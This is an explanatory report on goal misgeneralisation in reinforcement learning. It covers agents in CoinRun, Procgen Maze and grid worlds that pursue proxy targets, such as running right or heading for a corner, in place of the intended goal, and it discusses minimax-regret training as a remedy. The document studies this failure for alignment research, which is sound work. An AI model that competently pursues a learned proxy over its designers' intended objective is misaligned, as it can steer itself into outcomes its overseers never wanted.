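# Why trained agents keep moving in a sensible direction when they fail in new environments

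## The behaviour and its three proposed explanations

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. At every step the agent receives an observation of its environment and takes an action, and the environment returns a number, the reward. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In modern systems it is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights to make the total reward as large as possible. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the policy as π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s, and call the total reward expected from a given state the return. Since that sum could go on forever, researchers either cap the number of steps or give later rewards less weight.

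*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies a simple case, in which agents move through mazes of 8 by 8 squares. An agent receives +1 for reaching a goal object and −0.1 for every other step, and each attempt lasts at most 200 steps. An agent that reaches the goal in six steps therefore scores 0.5 (five steps at −0.1, then +1), and one that never reaches it scores −20.

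An agent trained on a single maze would learn little more than one sequence of moves, so researchers use a generator that builds a new maze from each random seed. The training distribution is the range of environments the generator produces in training. In Procgen, a suite of arcade-like games, agents usually train on 200 levels and are then tested on the full range. Those test levels are new but come from the same generator. Under a distribution shift, the test environments differ from the training ones in some respect, such as where the goal lies or how large the maze is, and the agent is then out of distribution.

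In a new environment, a trained agent often sets off in a sensible direction, covers part of the distance, and then stops, gets stuck in a corner or arrives somewhere else. This report uses "partial directional behaviour" to mean movement whose direction is clearly better than random but which does not end at the intended goal. The return does not capture this behaviour, so explaining it requires looking at the agent's path. Under Brown and Young's scheme, for example, an agent that halts two squares short of the goal scores −20, and so does an agent that wanders for 200 steps without reaching it.

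Agents often keep moving in a sensible direction because they have learned to follow a proxy, a feature that coincided with the intended goal in training but doesn't in the new environment. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels of the game CoinRun in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. They expect training to favour proxies that rest on simpler features than the intended goal, or that give feedback more often. Getting closer to the goal is a proxy of this kind. In an environment without dead ends, an agent that is getting closer to the goal is also on a path that leads to it.

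### Two kinds of failure, and one that fits neither

One possible explanation of partial directional behaviour is heuristic navigation, in which the policy chooses each move by a local rule, such as "reduce the distance to the goal" or "go right", and never works out a route. The rule worked well enough in the training environments but doesn't in the new one. A second possible explanation is goal misgeneralisation, in which the policy competently pursues a target other than the intended one, even though training rewarded the intended one. A third is capability loss, in which perception, route-finding or control no longer works well enough, whatever the target. The version that competes most directly with the other two explanations is an agent that still has the right target but has lost part of the skill needed to reach it.

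The literature mostly sorts these failures into two categories, which *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) defines by how the policy behaves. A policy that acts incompetently out of distribution shows capability misgeneralisation, and a policy that competently advances some high-level goal other than the intended one shows goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues credit two 2019 texts, one by Hubinger and colleagues and one by Mikulik, as perhaps the first to separate the categories explicitly. Mikulik's short note, *2-D Robustness*, proposed measuring how well a system holds up in new situations along two axes, roughly "capabilities" and "alignment", instead of the usual single score.

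One agent can fail in both ways. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a three-dimensional world full of obstacles, which has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know. In training, a partner bot that knows the order often walks ahead, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead kept the view normal and replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it round the obstacles and was penalised repeatedly, even though it could observe its own past reward. It scored far worse than a random policy.

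Heuristic navigation is hard to classify under this scheme. An agent that always steps towards the goal, for example, can get stuck behind a wall. It has the right target, since it turns to follow the goal if someone moves it, and it hasn't lost a skill, since it never could find routes. Langosco and colleagues class "move right" as goal misgeneralisation and call it a "directional proxy", which treats a local rule as if it were a goal. Under Ngo and colleagues' wording, the stuck agent could as easily count as incompetent. Shah and colleagues, and more recently *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), reserve "goal misgeneralisation" for agents that remain capable in the new setting. These stricter definitions don't settle the case either, because it is unclear whether an agent with only a good rule of thumb counts as capable.

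Robotics has clear cases of heuristic navigation because engineers write the rule themselves. *Pushing the Limits of Reactive Planning* (2024) describes a robot controller that does no planning and simply adds a pull towards the goal to many small pushes away from obstacles. It does surprisingly well in cluttered three-dimensional maps, but it gets stuck when the goal lies behind a wall and the pull and the pushes cancel out. *DRPA-MPPI* (2025) addresses this problem with a separate detour rule. When the software detects a likely trap, it replaces the pull towards the goal with a push away from the trap and a pull towards a temporary target beyond it, which takes the robot round U-shaped obstacles. Because the first controller's rule is known, we can tell that the stuck robot had the right target and had no planning ability to lose. No one has written down the rule a trained network follows,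 so the same path could fit any of the three explanations.

### A pocket in a grid

An invented example shows how completely the explanations can overlap. An agent moves on a grid whose squares are named by column and row, with columns running from −3 to 4 and row 0 at the bottom. It starts at (0,0), and the goal is at (4,0). Thin walls run along the upper sides of (1,0) and (2,0) and between (2,0) and (3,0). Together with the bottom edge of the grid, they make (1,0) and (2,0) a pocket that opens only to the left. The agent can move one square up, down, left or right, or stay put. It walks to (2,0) and stays there.

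Whether the agent made progress depends on how distance is measured, because each step took it closer to the goal by grid distance but further away by path distance. Grid distance is the number of rows plus columns between two squares, ignoring walls, and path distance is the number of steps on the shortest open route. At the start, the grid distance to the goal is 4 and the path distance is 6, since the agent has to go up one square, along row 1 for four squares and down one. At (2,0), the grid distance has fallen to 2, but the path distance has risen to 8 because the agent must walk back two squares before it can begin the same six-step route.

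An agent that takes a step only if it lowers the grid distance would follow this track. At (0,0), only the step right lowers the distance, because going up would raise it to 5. At (1,0), again only the step right lowers it. At (2,0), walls block the steps up and right, the edge blocks the step down, and going left would raise the distance to 3, so the agent stays there.

A learned target of "as far right as possible" can also produce this behaviour. Suppose the agent trained in straight corridors with the goal always at the right-hand end, and so learned to seek the right-hand end of whatever corridor it is in. The pocket is a corridor that ends at (2,0), so the agent has reached its target when it stops there. If the target were instead the right-hand edge of the whole grid, a competent agent would go round by row 1 and reach (4,1) in five steps. Stopping at (2,0) would then count against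 goal misgeneralisation, or would need a second fault to explain it.

Finally, suppose the agent is a planner with the right target and a faulty map. It computes shortest routes to (4,0), but its map lacks the wall between (2,0) and (3,0), so the best route on the map is four steps to the right. The agent takes two steps, hits the wall, doesn't add it to the map, and keeps trying the same step until time runs out. A log of attempted moves wouldn't distinguish this planner from an agent following a cruder distance rule that ignores walls, because both would keep trying to move right.

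To tell the mechanisms apart, we have to change the original setup. The table shows what each mechanism predicts if we move the goal to (−3,0), remove the pocket's walls, or correct the planner's map of the original grid.

| Mechanism | Goal moved to (−3,0) | Pocket removed | Map corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance-reducing rule | Reaches the goal in 3 steps | Reaches the goal in 4 steps | Stays at (2,0) |
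| Target: right-hand end of the corridor | Walks to (2,0) again | Walks to (4,0), where the goal happens to be | Stays at (2,0) |
| Planner whose map lacks the wall | Reaches the goal in 3 steps | Reaches the goal in 4 steps | Goes round and reaches the goal in 6 steps |

Moving the goal identifies the agent with the wrong target, since only that agent ignores the move. Correcting the map identifies the planner, since the other two mechanisms don't use a map. Removing the pocket doesn't distinguish between the three, because the goal in this grid is also the end of the row. If the row continued to column 6 and touching the goal did not end the attempt, the agent with the rightward target would walk past the goal. So an agent's success after an obstacle is removed is weak evidence that it had the right target.

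These predictions hold only for the mechanisms exactly as specified. A planner that remembered collisions, for example, would escape without help. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that shows how much depends on such assumptions. They were writing about inferring what humans want, but the result holds for any policy. If a planner is anything that turns a reward function into a policy, then for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return the policy in question. They argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't help much, because a planner that maximises a reward has an about equally simple counterpart that minimises the reward's negative and behaves identically.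 On that account, the agent in the pocket might have the goal of avoiding (2,0) and be consistently acting against that goal. Everyone rejects this explanation because of an assumption about what planners are like, which no amount of observed behaviour could establish.

### How researchers test the explanations

Behavioural tests put the agent in many environments and record where it goes. Brown and Young place two objects in a maze and count, over 100 attempts for each pair, how often the agent reaches one first, the other first, or neither. Such counts can show that a preference is stable, but they are weaker evidence of its cause, and it is easy to infer too much from consistency. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, usually draw at least 30 answers from a language model to the same question and split the error into bias, which stays the same across attempts, and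 variance, which changes between them. They interpret failures dominated by bias as the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective. The pocket is a counterexample. An agent that ends at (2,0) on every attempt has no variance, but it may be a planner with the right target and one wall missing from its map.

Controlled shifts change one factor at a time and leave the rest as it was in training. Each column of the table is meant to be such a shift. Kirk and colleagues argue that environments built purely by a random generator limit the precision of research because the experimenter cannot choose what varies, and they recommend adding factors that the experimenter can set. The change need not make the task harder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) simplified Atari games, and the agents' scores still fell sharply.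 The researchers attribute this to shortcuts learned in training. A fall in score shows that the agent depended on whatever changed, but only its track shows whether it then headed for a different place or floundered.

The remaining method is to look inside the network. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input, and a probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from them. For the pocket, a researcher could record activations on thousands of grids, train a probe to detect whether a wall stands to the right of (2,0), and check its output in the grid where the agent gets stuck. An output of "no wall" would favour the faulty-map explanation. But a probe can detect information that the network carries and never uses. A stronger test is an intervention, in which the researcher overwrites the activations so that they encode the wall and checks whether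 the agent now goes up at (0,0). This carries out the "map corrected" column on a real network, but it requires knowing where the map is, if there is one. It can also be hard to know which step to examine. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), a case study of agents that navigate web pages, finds that the cause of a failure can be spread over a whole run, while the environment changes at every step. Even in the pocket, the agent gets stuck at (2,0) because of the step it took earlier at (0,0).

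### Why the diagnosis matters

Whether it helps to make a failing agent better at its task depends on why it fails. Ngo and colleagues give the example of a policy that plans using a learned transition model, which predicts what each action will lead to, and a learned reward model, which scores the predicted outcomes. Improving the transition model should reduce capability failures, but if the reward model is biased, it can make matters worse, because the policy then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

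In the grid, correcting the agent's map can leave it farther from the goal. Suppose the goal is at (−3,0), and the agent has a faulty map and the wrong target in its broad form, the right-hand edge of the grid. The shortest route on its map runs along the bottom row, so it gets stuck in the pocket at (2,0), five steps from the goal. With a correct map, it goes round by row 1 and stops at (4,1), eight steps from the goal. *2-D Robustness* concludes that, for some systems, one might prefer total confusion in a new situation to competent pursuit of the wrong objective. Langosco and colleagues add that an incompetent agent can cause only accidents, while a capable one can steer itself into arbitrarily bad states.

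How often this happens in practice is less clear. A commenter under *2-D Robustness* conjectured that capability failures might disappear as systems grow while alignment failures get worse. Hägele and colleagues provide some evidence about growth from a toy experiment, in which they trained networks of increasing size to imitate a hand-written procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers take this to mean that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to keep a long sequence of actions coherent. But the training had a single objective and no proxy to confuse with it, so the experiment is a much better test of how skill grows than of which target a network learns. Ngo and colleagues' argument assumes that the model of the world and the target are separate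 parts, and they leave open how far an ordinary policy network, trained without such parts, plans towards any target.

If the agent does not plan, and heuristic navigation is the right explanation, the effect of more skill depends on which rule the network learned. A detour routine like the robots' would get the agent out of the pocket under either rule. It would then reach the goal if the rule is "reduce the distance to the goal", but if the rule is "go right", it would end up at the right-hand edge, wherever the goal is.

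## CoinRun: an agent that keeps running right

In CoinRun, a platform game from the Procgen suite, a real agent ends up at the right-hand edge wherever the goal is. The agent starts at the left-hand end of a level and has to run and jump past monsters, lava and other obstacles to reach a single coin. The coin earns 10 points, and nothing else affects the score. The level ends when the agent touches the coin or hits a monster.

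Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent received the screen one frame at a time and kept no memory of earlier frames. After 200 million steps of training, it finished these levels competently. In the test levels, the coin lay at a random spot that the agent could reach, but the agent generally ignored it and continued to the end wall.

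### How often the agent misses the coin

Langosco and colleagues counted capability failures on the training levels and goal misgeneralisation on the test levels. A capability failure meant that the agent died or got stuck, reaching neither the coin nor the end of the level. Goal misgeneralisation meant that it missed the coin but reached the end. Because the counts come from different levels, the two rates are not shares of one total, and an agent that died halfway through a test level would appear in neither. An agent still needs some skill to be included in the second count, because one that falls into lava never reaches the end.

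The rate of misses is hard to interpret without a baseline, because an agent that ignores the coin will still run into it whenever the coin is in its path. The researchers therefore computed how often an agent would hit a coin that was invisible to it. The trained agent missed the coin somewhat less often than this baseline predicted, even when every training level had the coin at the end. Taken at face value, this means that a visible coin slightly attracted the agent.

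Later work suggests that pull is very small. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2022 with a different training algorithm and a network with memory, and their agent also ran to the end. When they made the coin invisible in the test levels, its average reward hardly changed. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) compared a trained agent with a crude program that chose at random among moving right, jumping right and moving down and to the right. Over 50,000 test levels, the trained agent got the coin 59.13% of the time and the crude program 55.50%. The researchers think it plausible that the 3.63-point difference came from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. Their figures aren't comparable with those of Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline.

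Only the agent's path shows that it is running right rather than seeking the coin, because a 59% success rate could easily be mistaken for a partly learned interest in coins. Armstrong and colleagues show the agent at the end of a level, jumping repeatedly against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. The level doesn't end there, because reaching the wall ended a level only when the coin was beside it.

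The baseline also affects whether a policy counts as misgeneralising. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* requires that the policy's test reward be low and that its trajectories look more like those of a goal-directed policy than those of an undirected one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues define goal-directedness formally but leave "low reward" undefined. In CoinRun, 59% is low compared with an agent that always finds the coin, but slightly high compared with a program that has learned nothing.

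### A wall the agent can run through

Even if the agent ignores the coin, "right" could mean a place, such as the end wall, or a direction with no end point. Both lead to the same behavior in the training levels, because the agent reaches the wall and the coin together and the level ends. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between them by making the end wall permeable, so that the agent could keep running past it.

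The researchers were also interested in the critic, a second part of the network. Their training algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), trains an actor, which chooses the actions, alongside the critic, which estimates the reward still to come. During training, the critic's estimates help determine which of the actor's choices become more likely. After training, the actor plays without the critic, but researchers can still run the critic to see how much reward it predicts from each situation.

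To find out what the critic had learned, the researchers gave it 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a coin visible and some without. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. When the researchers computed which pixels most affected the estimates, they found that the end wall mattered at least as much as the coin. A critic that had learned to predict reward in the training levels would be expected to give these results, because being near the end wall in those levels always meant that 10 points were close.

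With the permeable wall, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall. If the actor had also favored that position, the agent would have stopped there or come back after passing through. Instead, it kept running all 114 times it reached the wall. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor follows "move right" while the critic values being at the wall, although both use the same visual features. They describe the actor as having learned a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", since moving right stands in for reaching the wall, which itself stands in for reaching the coin.

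We can't tell what an agent is heading for by looking at which situations its critic rates highest. A researcher who looked only at the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall, but it never did.

The experiment quite firmly rules out the possibility that the agent was competently seeking the end wall or the place where the coin used to be, because such an agent would not run past it 114 times. The result is weaker evidence that the agent seeks to be as far right as possible. The agent had never been beyond an end wall in training, so training had never rewarded or discouraged anything it might do there. A policy that seeks the far right would keep going right, but so would a policy that had merely learned to move right and met nothing to interrupt it.

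### Whether a direction is a goal

These two policies behave differently when the way right is blocked. If the only route onward first leads back to the left, a policy that competently seeks the far right takes the detour, while a policy that moves right and reacts to nearby hazards gets stuck, much like the robot controller that does no planning. The permeable wall can't distinguish the two policies because it removes an obstacle instead of adding one.

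CoinRun also takes less skill than a recording of the agent suggests, even though the agent seems to navigate purposefully as it jumps over hazards and times its way past monsters. Armstrong and colleagues' crude program, which doesn't look at the screen, reached the coin in more than half of the test levels. Many of those coins must have been early in a level, where the program had little to survive, so the result is weaker evidence about the whole route to the end. Still, moving right with a few learned reactions may be enough for most of the game.

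Whether we call this a goal depends partly on the definition. Langosco and colleagues use the word for goal-directed behaviour in general. For Shah and colleagues, a policy's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well, even if the policy doesn't represent the goal internally. "Get to the right-hand end" meets that definition. But under such a definition, goal misgeneralisation is not an alternative to heuristic navigation, since a good enough rule of thumb also performs the task well. For the word "goal" to add anything to a description of the agent's path, it should imply that the agent will find another way when the usual one fails. The CoinRun experiments don't directly support that prediction, so "learned direction" is the safer description.

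Some evidence from inside the network suggests that the coin plays almost no part in the agent's decisions. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a CoinRun agent ask for help when it was uncertain. The help came from a second agent that had trained on levels with randomly placed coins. The first agent rarely asked for help when it met a coin in an unusual place, where one would hope it would be uncertain. It asked most often at the far right wall, after it had already missed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better than asking when the agent's choice of action was uncertain. The researchers suspect that this was because random requests brought help earlier in the level.

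They then trained a separate program on the test levels to decide at every step whether the agent or the helper should act. When this program received the raw screen, it called the helper on 11.4% of steps with the coin present and never when the coin was absent. When it instead received the agent's internal features (the activations in the second-to-last layer of its policy network), it called the helper less often with the coin present (6.1% of steps) than without it (13.4%). It had learned to call the helper near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all.

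That conclusion is a little too strong, because a program can leave information unused if it finds an easier way to score well. A probe trained to read the coin's position from the features would be a more direct test. But if the inference is right, the agent never learned to pick out the coin, which is also evidence against capability loss.

Langosco and colleagues' conference slides illustrate capability failure with a version of CoinRun whose contrast has been altered, so that the agent receives a corrupted image of the level. The agent may fail even if the coin has not moved, because it may no longer recognise a monster or the edge of a platform. The slides give no measurements for this case. Moving the coin, on the other hand, leaves the agent's handling of obstacles largely intact. A failure under altered contrast does not by itself show which target the agent had, because an agent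 that seeks coins and one that only runs right could both fall into the same pit.

### Two per cent of levels

If the agent ignores the coin because training never made the coin matter, adding a few levels where it does matter should change the behaviour. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents on mixtures of levels, with the coin at the end in most and at a random spot in the rest. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made agents much less likely to miss it and run to the end, and larger shares reduced this failure further. Shah and colleagues made a milder change, placing the coin at random within the last 20% of each training level, and the resulting agents could cope with coins anywhere in the level.

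This rules out the network's design as the explanation, because the same kind of network, trained by the same algorithm, can learn to detect a coin in the middle of a level and go to it. What the network learned depended on its training levels, and the original levels did not reward going to the coin any more than going to the right-hand end.

The agent trained on different levels may have learned new skills as well as a new target, so the 2% result doesn't show that the original agent had all the necessary skills and merely applied them to the wrong target. More varied training also tends to fix plain failures of skill, so a failure that disappears with variety could have come from either a lack of skill or a wrong target.

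Shah and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if it can learn to do the task well with only a little further training, compared with learning from scratch. Armstrong and colleagues came close to running that test. They used a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI, which first had the agent explore 50 test levels without any reward. The algorithm then produced two candidate reward functions, which were in effect "reach the right-hand end" and "get the coin". The agent trained on the second for another 100,000 steps, compared with 200 million steps in the standard agent's training. It then got the coin in 71.70% of test levels, and it turned back for a coin in the situation where the standard agent had stayed at the wall.

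So the agent could at least quickly learn the skills needed to go back for a coin. After retraining, it still missed more than a quarter of the coins, and the evidence comes from a company's report on its own product. Together with Trinh and colleagues' result, this evidence suggests that before retraining the agent could move around the level well enough but had never learned to connect the coin with its actions.

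### An agent that runs out of monsters

The experimenters moved the coin, but an agent can also cause such a change by its own success, as Shah and colleagues showed in a grid world with monsters. The 14-by-14 grid begins with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point when a monster catches it, unless it is carrying a shield, in which case both monster and shield disappear. Monsters sometimes move twice in a turn, so the agent can't simply outrun them. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone.

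The researchers trained agents on attempts of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested all of them on attempts of 200. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so an agent trained only on short attempts has little chance to learn what to do without them. In the 200-step tests, trained agents often destroyed every monster. The agent trained on 25 steps then kept collecting shields, though there was nothing left to protect it from, and it collected fewer apples than the agent trained on 200 steps. The agent trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields at about the same rate as an agent moving at random.

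Unlike in CoinRun, the short training contained some of the information needed to tell the two goals apart. The agent received points for eating apples but none for picking up shields. A policy that valued shields for their own sake still did well, because shields were nearly always useful within 25 steps. Correct feedback is therefore not enough if training rarely or never includes situations where pursuing the wrong goal lowers the score.

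Capability loss explains this poorly, because the agent kept collecting shields efficiently. But Shah and colleagues place its behaviour between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters". The agent may have learned a goal that mixes shields and apples, or a habit that weakens as the grid looks less like training, and counts of collected objects can't be used to distinguish the two.

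### Training against the largest regret

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) generalized these observations into an account of when training permits the failure. They take two reward functions, a true goal and a proxy goal, and sort levels by whether the difference between them matters. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. In a distinguishing level, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible true return by more than some amount C. A CoinRun level with the coin at the end is non-distinguishing, and most levels with the coin elsewhere are distinguishing.

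Distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training set and a larger share β of the environments where the agent is later used. In Langosco and colleagues' original experiment, α was 0, and in their 2% experiment it was about 0.02. The dangerous case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1, because the proxy then looks fine throughout training and fails almost everywhere afterwards.

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy with the highest expected value, which is the average return over the training levels. The alternative uses regret. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is the gap between the best possible return in that level and the return that π gets:

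G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ), where the maximum is over all policies π′.

Minimax regret training aims to minimize the policy's largest regret. It is like a game against an adversary who sees the policy and then chooses the levels where it falls furthest short of what was achievable.

Suppose there are 1,000 training levels, each with a best possible return of 1, and the coin is at the end in all but one. The first agent always runs to the end. It gets the full return in 999 levels and nothing in the other, so its average return is 0.999 and its largest regret is 1. The second agent always goes to the coin but is slightly clumsy and scores 0.99 in every level, so its average return is 0.99 and its largest regret is 0.01. Training for expected value would select the first agent, while training for minimax regret would select the second.

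The first theorem concerns expected value. Real training never finds an exactly optimal policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it stops at a policy whose average return is within a small margin ε of the best, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They prove that if α is no larger than ε, some policy within that margin pursues the proxy optimally in the new environments and falls more than βC short of the best true return there. To prove this, they construct a policy that follows the proxy everywhere. It loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the margin. In the new environments, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels.

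The second theorem guarantees that any policy within ε of the minimax regret, the smallest possible worst-case regret, is also within ε of the best true return under every mixture of levels, including the one in which the agent will be used. This holds because, if the policy can observe which level it is in, one policy can in principle play every level perfectly, so the minimax regret is 0. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on every level.

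The first result shows that ordinary training may end in the bad policy, but we can't use it to predict that training will, because it deliberately leaves out what networks find easy to learn. In CoinRun, if an agent that ignores the coin still hits it about 59% of the time, as Armstrong and colleagues found, then random coins in 2% of training levels lower its average score by only about 0.8% of the maximum. An agent could therefore keep running right and remain very close to optimal, yet that small share of levels was enough to change what the agents learned.

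The second theorem assumes that the designers can train the agent in distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct there. It also assumes an adversary that always finds the worst mixture, although the guarantee weakens only in proportion to the adversary's errors. The guarantee can become much weaker when the agent can't observe everything relevant about its level, because some regret is then unavoidable. It also covers only returns, so a policy can satisfy it either by pursuing the right target or by following an excellent set of rules.

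The researchers tested the idea in three 13-by-13 grid worlds, where a mouse moves among scattered walls. The table shows how large the share of distinguishing levels had to be before ordinary training stopped producing goal misgeneralisation.

| Grid world | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Share needed by ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese elsewhere | About 10% |
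| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

In Keys and Chests, the agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. The proxy goal is to collect keys for their own sake, which does little harm when keys are scarce but wastes time when they are plentiful.

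The 2% figure is evidently not special. It was the smallest non-zero share that Langosco and colleagues tried, and it would have been too small in two of these three worlds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also checked that the failing agents had kept their skills. The agents did well in the usual levels, and they did well at the proxy in distinguishing levels, so capability loss is an unlikely explanation. They could still be navigating by heuristic in the corner world, where a rule such as "go up and left" may get past many of the scattered walls.

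For minimax regret, the researchers used two existing methods that approximate the adversary. The first stores levels where the current policy seems to have high regret and trains the policy on them. The second also makes random edits to the stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting square. Both methods need an estimate of the best possible return in each level, for which the researchers used the highest return the agent had achieved there. For comparison, they also computed the true best return with a path-finding program, which would not be available in most real tasks.

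In most cases, both methods chose distinguishing levels far more often than chance, which gave the agent more practice in situations that penalise the proxy. With cheese in the corner, both prevented goal misgeneralisation when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training failed to. The editing method using the exact best return prevented it in all three worlds at every non-zero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

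The choice of regret as the measure also matters. An adversary that looked only for the lowest return would favour levels where the cheese is walled off, since every policy scores 0 there, and the agent would learn nothing from them. These levels have no regret, so the two methods soon drop them from their stores. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training for the best worst-case return can produce goal misgeneralisation when some levels offer little return to any policy.

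The clearest exception is Keys and Chests, where the editing method did worse than ordinary training when it had to rely on the practical estimate of regret. That estimate uses only the agent's own past performance to judge what was achievable. In a level with ten keys and three chests, an agent that spends its time on keys seldom gets a high return by chance, so its best recorded return stays low. The method therefore estimates the regret as small, even though the agent could have done much better.

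The other limit is the supply of distinguishing levels. The method without edits can only replay levels that the generator has already produced, so it becomes less effective as distinguishing levels become rarer. In the main experiments, the edits couldn't create distinguishing levels from other levels either. When the researchers allowed edits that could, for instance by moving the cheese, the editing method prevented goal misgeneralisation even when the generator produced no distinguishing levels. The original CoinRun training set has no distinguishing levels, so searching for high-regret levels would have helped that agent only if the search could move the coin.

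## A maze agent that heads for the top-right corner

The CoinRun agent could ignore the coin throughout training without losing any reward. The same was only partly true of the cheese in Maze, another Procgen game in which Langosco and colleagues trained agents. The agent, shown as a mouse, starts in the bottom-left corner of a maze and has to reach the cheese. The mazes range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares, and walls fill the rest of the screen around the smaller ones. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares, and an agent that takes a wrong turning has to retrace its steps.

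During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner of the maze. When the researchers moved it to random spots, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. This result is much like CoinRun, except that the proxy is a place, so the agent has somewhere to stop.

The researchers then loosened the link between the cheese and the corner. They trained a series of networks with the cheese at a random spot inside a square region at the top right, varying the region's side from 1 to 16 squares. Networks trained with larger regions did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but the agents kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, because even a small region makes the corner an imperfect guide to the cheese.

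With a region of 5 by 5 squares, for example, an agent that walked to the corner and waited there would miss the cheese in many training mazes. The trained agent reached the cheese in nearly every attempt, so it must have learned to use the cheese's position for at least the last few steps. But in a large training maze, the routes to the cheese and to the corner differ only within a few squares of the corner, so a policy could do very well by heading for the top right and turning towards the cheese only when close to it.

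Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined this 5-by-5 network in detail in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. It has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers. Each of these layers applies the same small filters across its whole input, so each output value depends on a small patch of the previous layer. The network receives a 64-by-64-pixel picture of the entire maze and chooses either to move in one of four directions or to stay put. It has no memory, so each choice depends only on the current picture. The training otherwise matched CoinRun's.

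### The fork between cheese and corner

If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, the agent's path is little evidence of which one it is heading for, because it would reach the cheese either way. Mini and colleagues therefore concentrated on mazes with a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. They ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 runs in which the maze had a decision square and the cheese lay outside the training region.

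The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs. A similar rate was weak evidence in CoinRun, where a program that never looked at the screen got the coin more than half the time. In these mazes, the cheese is always off the route to the corner, so an agent that just walked to the corner would almost always miss it. The 71.4% rate is therefore good evidence that the cheese attracts the agent, even in places where it never appeared during training.

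To find out when the attraction wins, the researchers tried to predict the outcome of each run from features of the maze. They settled on three distances:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square
- the path distance from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

They used logistic regression, which multiplies each distance by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. They fitted the weights on 80% of the runs and tested the predictions on the rest, averaging over ten random splits. The predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that the agent reaches the cheese. All three weights were negative, so the agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of the distances was larger.

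| Distances used for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without cheese to corner (straight line) | 75.9% |
| Without decision square to cheese (path) | 81.9% |
| Without decision square to cheese (straight line) | 81.7% |
| None (always predict "reaches the cheese") | 71.4% |

The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is the most interesting of the three for understanding how the agent navigates. An agent that planned routes and assigned fixed values to the cheese and the corner would normally consider only path distance, since the number of steps determines how long the reward takes to arrive. If straight-line distance also matters, the agent is more likely to go for cheese that looks close on the screen, even when the path is just as long. Mini and colleagues conclude that visual closeness to the cheese triggers the agent to pursue it.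 This would fit a local rule better than a planner, although a planner that estimated path lengths badly, partly from straight-line distance, could show the same effect.

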